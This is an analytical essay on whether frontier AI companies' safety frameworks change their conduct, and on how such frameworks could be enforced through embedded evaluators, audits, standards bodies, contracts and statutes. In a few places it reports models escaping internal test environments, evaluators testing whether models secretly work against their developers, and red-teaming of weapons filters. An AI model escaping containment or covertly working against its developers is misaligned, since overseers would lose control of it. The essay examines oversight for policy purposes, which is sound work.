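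The delay may have cost Anthropic less than four months of sales, because developers need time to test any new model and its partners had access throughout. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that some researchers were wary for similar reasons, and that Anthropic called for a pause in AI development only days after confidentially filing to sell shares.

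Government action may explain the last few weeks of the delay, but not why Anthropic held back the Mythos-class models from February to May. According to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), June's executive order on early government access covered models that reached a threshold on a classified benchmark. Officials reportedly also intervened that month to limit the release of the Mythos-class models.

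By October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders a head start of only months.

### A safety goal met early

A smaller case has a much clearer record. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of becoming as good as its bug bounty participants at getting past its weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

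Anthropic then built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties the company had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic marked the goal complete on October 6.

A published goal can keep a project from slipping when other work seems more urgent, and the company went on to do exactly what this one described. But Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged the result. It also sells models that depend on these filters, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in them even without a roadmap. A goal that proved harder than expected would be a better test. Anthropic archives the goals it substantially modifies along with those it completes, so readers will be able to see whether it keeps a difficult goal or weakens it.

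### What did Anthropic pause in November 2026?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had held back work on its most advanced models. News reports ran several decisions together. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a release, but the six weeks applied to training. The passages of the essay that Johnson and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduce describe three separate steps:

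| What Anthropic held back | Until when | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest, at least six weeks late | To protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve, with no date | The filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models |
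| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | No date given | To continue testing and strengthen its monitoring and controls |

The release pause applies to new models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay, and that smaller research projects are continuing during the training delay.

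#### Did the policy require it?

Commitments have probably not changed what companies did. Amodei called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework requires a delay only for a model past the automated-research threshold, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its closest rivals all have strong safeguards.

Anthropic had decided by November 10 that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is hard to reconcile with a clear lead. He also did not include the strength of rivals' safeguards in his stated reasons for the training delay.

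Another part of the policy is more relevant to the release pause. Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. If a new model's filters fell below that level, Anthropic would have a reason under this plan to delay the release. But Amodei wrote more generally about misuse and the standard that "we believe more capable models require", so it isn't clear how much this plan influenced the pause.

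The policy may also have influenced the training delay without requiring it. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment at the automated-research threshold. Amodei said the company needed time for those two subjects. Anthropic had warned investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then told them on November 10 that it had met it. The timing suggests a link, but the company has not said that one decision led to the other.

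The limit on internal use may have come from an ordinary procedure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally.

Anthropic had dropped its compulsory pause commitment in February, so a company can evidently pause without one. But the public no longer has the assurance that it will do so next time.

#### What did the pause cost?

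Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those transfers would be harder to fake than a delay, because employees would know whether they had been moved.

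A reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have been due for a gap anyway. If it had just finished pretraining other models, it could use the six weeks for the later stages of their training and lose very little. Another reader answered that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is a reasonable hope, but an employee might see nothing improper in a schedule that happened to suit the company. An outsider would need the training plan from before the decision to settle the point.

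Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. But rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise doesn't prove the pause was good for business. Nolan reports that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours and that some experts doubted them.

The company was also under unusual public pressure. It had gone public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion. The day before, a group led by the Center for AI Safety had issued a statement about the company's risk-taking. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. California had just sued OpenAI, and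 a Congress more likely to regulate AI was due in January. Any of these could have made a pause attractive, although Amodei says that no safety incident prompted it.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop its successors. Amodei proposes that a law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes for Anthropic and its rivals alike. That fits the two-developer game, in which a company that is careful alone does worst.

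### Is Anthropic racing despite its policy?

Some critics think these delays distract from the larger fact that Anthropic is building very powerful AI as fast as its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead a "race to the top" on safety, pushing other companies into both races. He also thinks its idea of the "top" is far too low. A critic quoted by Scientific American thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

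Amodei replied publicly to another critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode, on October 21. Calvin had said that Anthropic wasn't properly answering objections to a leaked AI safety bill that the company had drafted. According to Constantin, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer, including the Mythos delay, the strict biological filters and Anthropic's role in SB 53. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

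A list of examples chosen by a chief executive can't show how often the company put safety first, because it leaves out the times the company didn't. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

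If he is right, careful conduct helps a company attract staff and customers, which partly offsets the expense. That is good for safety, but it makes it harder to tell whether a promise led to any particular act, because the company also had a commercial reason for it.

RogerDearnaley, another reader who replied to StanislavKrym, used illustrative odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own. In this example, things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic built the most powerful AI quickly, and 60% of the time if anyone else did. If Anthropic stopped and a rival replaced it, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%. The argument depends entirely on those two figures. Every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

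Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets the company continue when a careless rival is close behind, so racing doesn't necessarily break the policy. Much of the criticism is therefore about what the policy permits.

### Promises that did little

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its promise to share test results. The failure is telling because publishing a safety report is far easier than delaying a model. Other leading developers did publish reports, but OpenAI had already published one for GPT-4 before it promised anything to the White House. Company habits may explain the difference better than the commitments do. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so a lapse like xAI's could lead to a fine.

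#### Anthropic's own list

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had failed to follow its first policy to the letter. Two were the late round of tests and the missing testing techniques. Anthropic had also replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. In one area, it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer.

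Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. In three of the four cases it responded by changing or clarifying the rule. In the fourth, which involved weak testing techniques, it changed its practice instead by starting to track the gaps.

Anthropic's list of failures is weak evidence against its policy. A test run three days late on a three-month schedule was still run, and it might not have been without the schedule. Anthropic could also draw up the list only because the policy was specific enough to break. A company with a vaguer framework would have had fewer failures to report, as would a company that didn't look for them.

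#### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had made the White House and Seoul commitments long before the Hugging Face break-in, yet it ignored its staff's security warnings, according to the *New York Times* report of September 2026.

A developer could keep many of those promises and still lose control of a model during a test. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability, but requires them during development only for a model with Critical capability. The White House list includes red-teaming and protecting model weights, but little about keeping a model contained while a company tests it.

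Ignored warnings also look clearer after an accident than they did before it. Staff at a large company raise many concerns, and most are not followed by a disaster. Judging OpenAI's managers fairly would require knowing how specific these warnings were and how many others the managers received.

Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, as well as OpenAI, escaped from internal test environments. Anthropic's framework did not prevent such escapes, even though it had earned the highest grades in two independent comparisons.

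OpenAI paused its model training for a time after the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Earlier warnings from staff had not stopped training.

### What can these cases establish?

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies. Amodei acknowledged this in September, writing of Anthropic's own safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

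Selective disclosure can make a company look much better at keeping its promises than it is. Suppose a company faces 20 decisions in which a promise conflicts with profit. It keeps the promise five times and announces all five. It breaks the promise 15 times, but outsiders learn of only three. From what they can see, the company kept its promise 63% of the time (five of eight), when the true figure is 25% (five of 20).

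Public evidence can also understate the effect of a commitment. If managers never propose a reckless launch because they know the policy forbids it, the company has no decision to announce. Leaks and lawsuits also tend to reveal failures.

Outside reviewers with access to private records can correct some of this. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. However, METR was examining an estimate of risk, and a different kind of review would be needed to find out what the company would have done without its policy.

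The ASL-3 case is good evidence that a commitment can decide a close question, at least in a company that takes it seriously. The commitment named the safeguard in advance and specified what to do in case of doubt. The Grok 4 case shows that a company can fail to take even an easy step it has committed to. None of the cases can show how often commitments work, because nobody has a full list of the decisions in which a company could have kept or broken one.

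| Case | Did a commitment come first and call for the act? | Was the act costly? | Did companies without the commitment do the same? | Could something else explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes, under its rule about doubtful results | Yes, in staff time and some customers' goodwill | Unclear, because the main comparable companies had similar frameworks | Partly, by fear of a disaster or a lawsuit |
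| Anthropic holds back Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | No cyber threshold in its voluntary policy called for it | Yes, though some of the delay may have been ordinary testing | No clean comparison, because officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model | Yes, by fear of misuse, publicity and, in June, government pressure |
| Anthropic meets its red-teaming goal, October 2026 | Yes, but as a non-binding goal | Moderately, in research time | Unknown | Yes, because it needs good filters for its products |
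| Anthropic pauses general releases, announced November 2026 | Probably not, though its plan to keep ASL-3 protections may have played a part | Probably, but nobody outside knows which launches it delayed | Unknown | Yes, by public criticism, legal risk and coming legislation |
| Anthropic delays training, announced November 2026 | Probably not, though its research threshold may have influenced it | Yes, if training would otherwise have begun in November | OpenAI paused training after an accident | Yes, by the same pressures |
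| Anthropic falls short of its testing rules, 2024 | Yes, but it didn't fully comply | Full compliance would have cost some time | Unknown | Yes, by immature methods and limited time |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card, 2025 | Yes, but it didn't comply | Compliance would have been cheap | OpenAI published a similar report before it made any promise | Yes, because no frontier law yet required a report |
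| OpenAI reportedly ignores staff warnings before July 2026 | Only partly, because its promises said little about containing models in tests | Better containment might have slowed its work | Models also escaped at other companies, with and without strong frameworks | Yes, by competition and by doubt about how serious the warnings were |

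## What can make a company framework enforceable?

To enforce a company framework, someone outside the company has to detect breaches and penalize the company for them. A plain pledge does little to make this possible, and a detailed statute can provide for it, but legislators are slow to write one and may get the details wrong. Several designs fall between a pledge and a statute. External audits mainly make breaches easier to detect, while contracts and liability law mainly increase the penalties.

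### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release, which is too late according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that outsiders can't judge by testing the finished model, such as whether monitoring covers every copy the company runs.

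An embedded evaluator works inside a company while it develops a model. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give such evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can make them remove some sensitive information from their reports but can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

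A month later OpenAI announced four teams with narrower jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
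| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

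This is less than Altman promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four teams seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from reporting something embarrassing.

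OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026).

#### What the evaluators can publish

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, but readers then have to take the evaluator's word for its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and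 couldn't discuss.

Even so, the public learned something new through METR's access. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the speed-up in its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

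OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce is more limited in what it can publish. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Its complete findings, including those on internal models, go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

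In all these arrangements, the developer still writes the framework. The evaluator can embarrass the company but can't fine it or stop a release. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company for money, access or friendship may hesitate to criticise it. Gyges doubts METR's independence partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

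Strict rules on friendships between evaluators and company staff would shrink the pool of qualified evaluators, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know each other. Financial ties are easier to fix. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially, but it is paying one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture.

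According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could afford to lose the work, but the managers who run the account might not want to. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the evaluator's funding should come from a shared fund or the government, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

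Financial auditing shows how business ties between auditors and their clients can go wrong. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors.

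Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The result supports Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random. But pollution is easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model, so rechecking might work less well for AI.

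The six companies in the White House accord can choose their own auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor calls for rules for auditors, partly to stop careless ones from undercutting careful ones. Without a minimum standard, a company could hire whoever offers the quickest and cheapest approval. Rules could set the least testing that counts as an audit, ban conflicts of interest and require auditors to report urgent dangers to the government.

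Some rules for checking company frameworks already exist, but they are voluntary, like the frameworks themselves. OpenAI's arrangements cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce will report its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### A standards body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

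FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates over 3,000 American stockbroking firms, which fund it through fees. It writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. Its power comes from Congress, which requires firms that trade securities for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and requires nearly all of them to join FINRA too. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

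Without a statute, an AI body could copy the rules and the inspections but not this threat, because a company that disliked a decision could resign and go on selling its models. The body could collect a fine only if the company had agreed in advance to pay, and it couldn't demand records from a developer that never joined. Competition law could also limit how the body punished its members, as it does for other trade associations.

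A statute wouldn't remove every problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If an AI body needed to block a dangerous model within days, a government agency would probably have to review its decision just as quickly. The body would also have only about five large members, so any one of them could have far more influence over it than a single broker has over FINRA.

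Google's Kent Walker proposed an independent organisation called the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Established audit firms would check each company every year, at first mainly on whether it had followed its own stated process. Such a check could reveal that a company had skipped a test, but not that its process was too weak.

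Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to find faults. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate any they find and to use the tests to learn about a competitor's product.

### Contracts, insurance and lawsuits

A government can set conditions as a customer without regulating anyone. For example, a federal contract could require a developer to follow its published safety framework, and the agency could end the contract after a breach. If the developer knowingly lied about its compliance to get paid, it could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposed the lie could receive a share of the money recovered.

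The Trump administration has already used purchasing in this way for a different purpose. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of political neutrality, under contracts that make suppliers pay for removing models that don't comply. That month the Defense Department awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing one of these contracts would cost a developer far more than California's maximum fine for a single violation.

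But contract conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, and perhaps only to the models they sell to it. Officials who rely on a model may also overlook a breach to avoid losing it. A military customer might even prefer fewer safeguards.

Insurance gives the job of checking developers to a company that loses money if something goes wrong. An insurer could charge a careful developer less or refuse to cover one that skipped its tests. Nuclear plants, for example, could hardly get insurance without INPO's inspections. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe the frameworks are meant to prevent. The damage could also exceed any policy, and an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of a $10 billion disaster has little reason to worry about the rest.

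Lawsuits can make a framework enforceable without a new regulator. A company's own rules don't usually settle what counts as reasonable care, but American courts often let victims use a breach of those rules as evidence of negligence. Like SB 53, the threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Lawmakers can encourage companies to adopt good standards by offering legal protection to those that do. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data. But a company could gain such protection without reducing the risk. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with an expected liability of $20 million, could get complete protection from a $5 million audit. It would save $15 million even if the audit made the model no safer, and people harmed by the model would get no compensation.

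Amodei opposes this trade. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone.

### Laws that take effect in stages

Legislators can require the easiest steps first and add others as the methods improve. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, for example, took effect a year before the fines for breaking them, which gave companies time to prepare and the regulator time to hire staff. But phasing in requirements also gives opponents time to remove the later steps, as they did with the audits once planned for SB 53.

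In November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider control over the pace of frontier development. He called the plan "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hopes to "formalize" those steps over time. Congress could then draw on some experience, though only from a company that chose which steps to try.

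OpenAI wants state laws to lead to a national standard, a plan it calls "reverse federalism". Each state law would require a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews.

OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER bill, a bipartisan House proposal that would make frontier developers embed outside evaluators, according to a September Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. If the bill defined access loosely enough that six weeks with a few models and some selected documents counted, companies could comply without letting evaluators see much. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

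### What the companies ask for

In July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all favoured outside testing before release and a single US-led body to set standards (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). But they disagreed about how much power the government should have. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, so it may no longer reflect everything the company wants.

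| Company | Could the government stop a release? | Who would check? | What about state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, a new agency could block a model with a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one safeguard | Keep them unless a federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
| Google | It proposes certification through FARO instead of a broad power to block | Established audit firms, every year | No explicit position on overriding them |
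| Meta | No, it rejects review before release | It doesn't mention external audits | It focuses on cooperation with the US government |
| Microsoft | Yes, a regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Its president has criticised the current patchwork |
| OpenAI | It doesn't address whether CAISI could halt a release | Independent auditors, and CAISI as the main government tester | Use them as a bridge to a national standard |

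Meta instead offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. That could give officials an earlier warning than a test just before launch. But Meta also argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, so officials who found a problem might have no way to act on it.

Smaller developers have reason to worry about who writes the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, the Canadian developer, among the competitors that have pushed back against the large companies' proposals. If a law required every developer to use an approved evaluation team, and the few experienced teams were busy at Anthropic and OpenAI, a small company might wait months to release a fairly harmless model. Size thresholds would help, as they do in California.

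Civil-society groups worry more that checks will have no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen would add standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Pielemeier and colleagues want governance that includes more people and starts from human rights, with clear rules on who is liable. Even a good audit of weapons safeguards won't help someone wrongly rejected by an automated hiring system.

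### One missed test under four designs

Suppose a framework commits the company to repeating its cyberattack tests, which take two weeks, on the finished version of every model. After finding nothing alarming when it tested a version from a month earlier, the team launches the final version without repeating the tests. If a six-week delay would cost $50 million in sales, as in the earlier example, skipping these tests gains the company about $17 million.

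If a framework is only a pledge and the company announces that it "tested the model for cyber risks", outsiders have little reason to suspect that it tested a different version unless an employee tells them.

Under an audited pledge, an evaluator can compare the test date with the date of the final training run. The company may call those dates confidential, but the evaluator can say it had to leave something out. But if the evaluator's report appears four months after the launch, customers and hackers have had the model all that time.

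A standards body could ask for a company's test results before certifying its model. Without a statute, the company could still launch the model uncertified and risk losing its membership in the body. A statute like the one behind FINRA would let the body suspend sales, subject to review by a government agency.

A statute that a regulator enforces directly could require the same test, but the regulator still has to discover that the company skipped it. The table uses invented chances of discovery and assumes that exposure costs the company $20 million in lost business, before any penalty:

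| Design | Chance of discovery | Total cost if discovered | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pledge | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Audited pledge | 60% | $20 million | $12 million |
| Standards body without a statute, with an agreed $5 million fine | 60% | $25 million | $15 million |
| Standards body with a statute, and a six-week ban on sales | 60% | $70 million | $42 million |
| Statute with California's maximum fine and few inspectors | 20% | $21 million | $4.2 million |
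| Statute with a fine of 3% of a $10 billion turnover and few inspectors | 20% | $320 million | $64 million |

The company gains $17 million by skipping the test. The expected cost of skipping it is higher than that only under the standards body backed by a statute and under the statute with the larger fine. The law with a small fine and few inspectors deters the company less than the audited pledge does. Adding auditors to that law would raise the chance of discovery to 60%, but the expected cost would be $12.6 million, still less than the gain. Even a large fine comes after the launch, whereas requiring a certificate before the company can sell the model would reveal the missing test beforehand.
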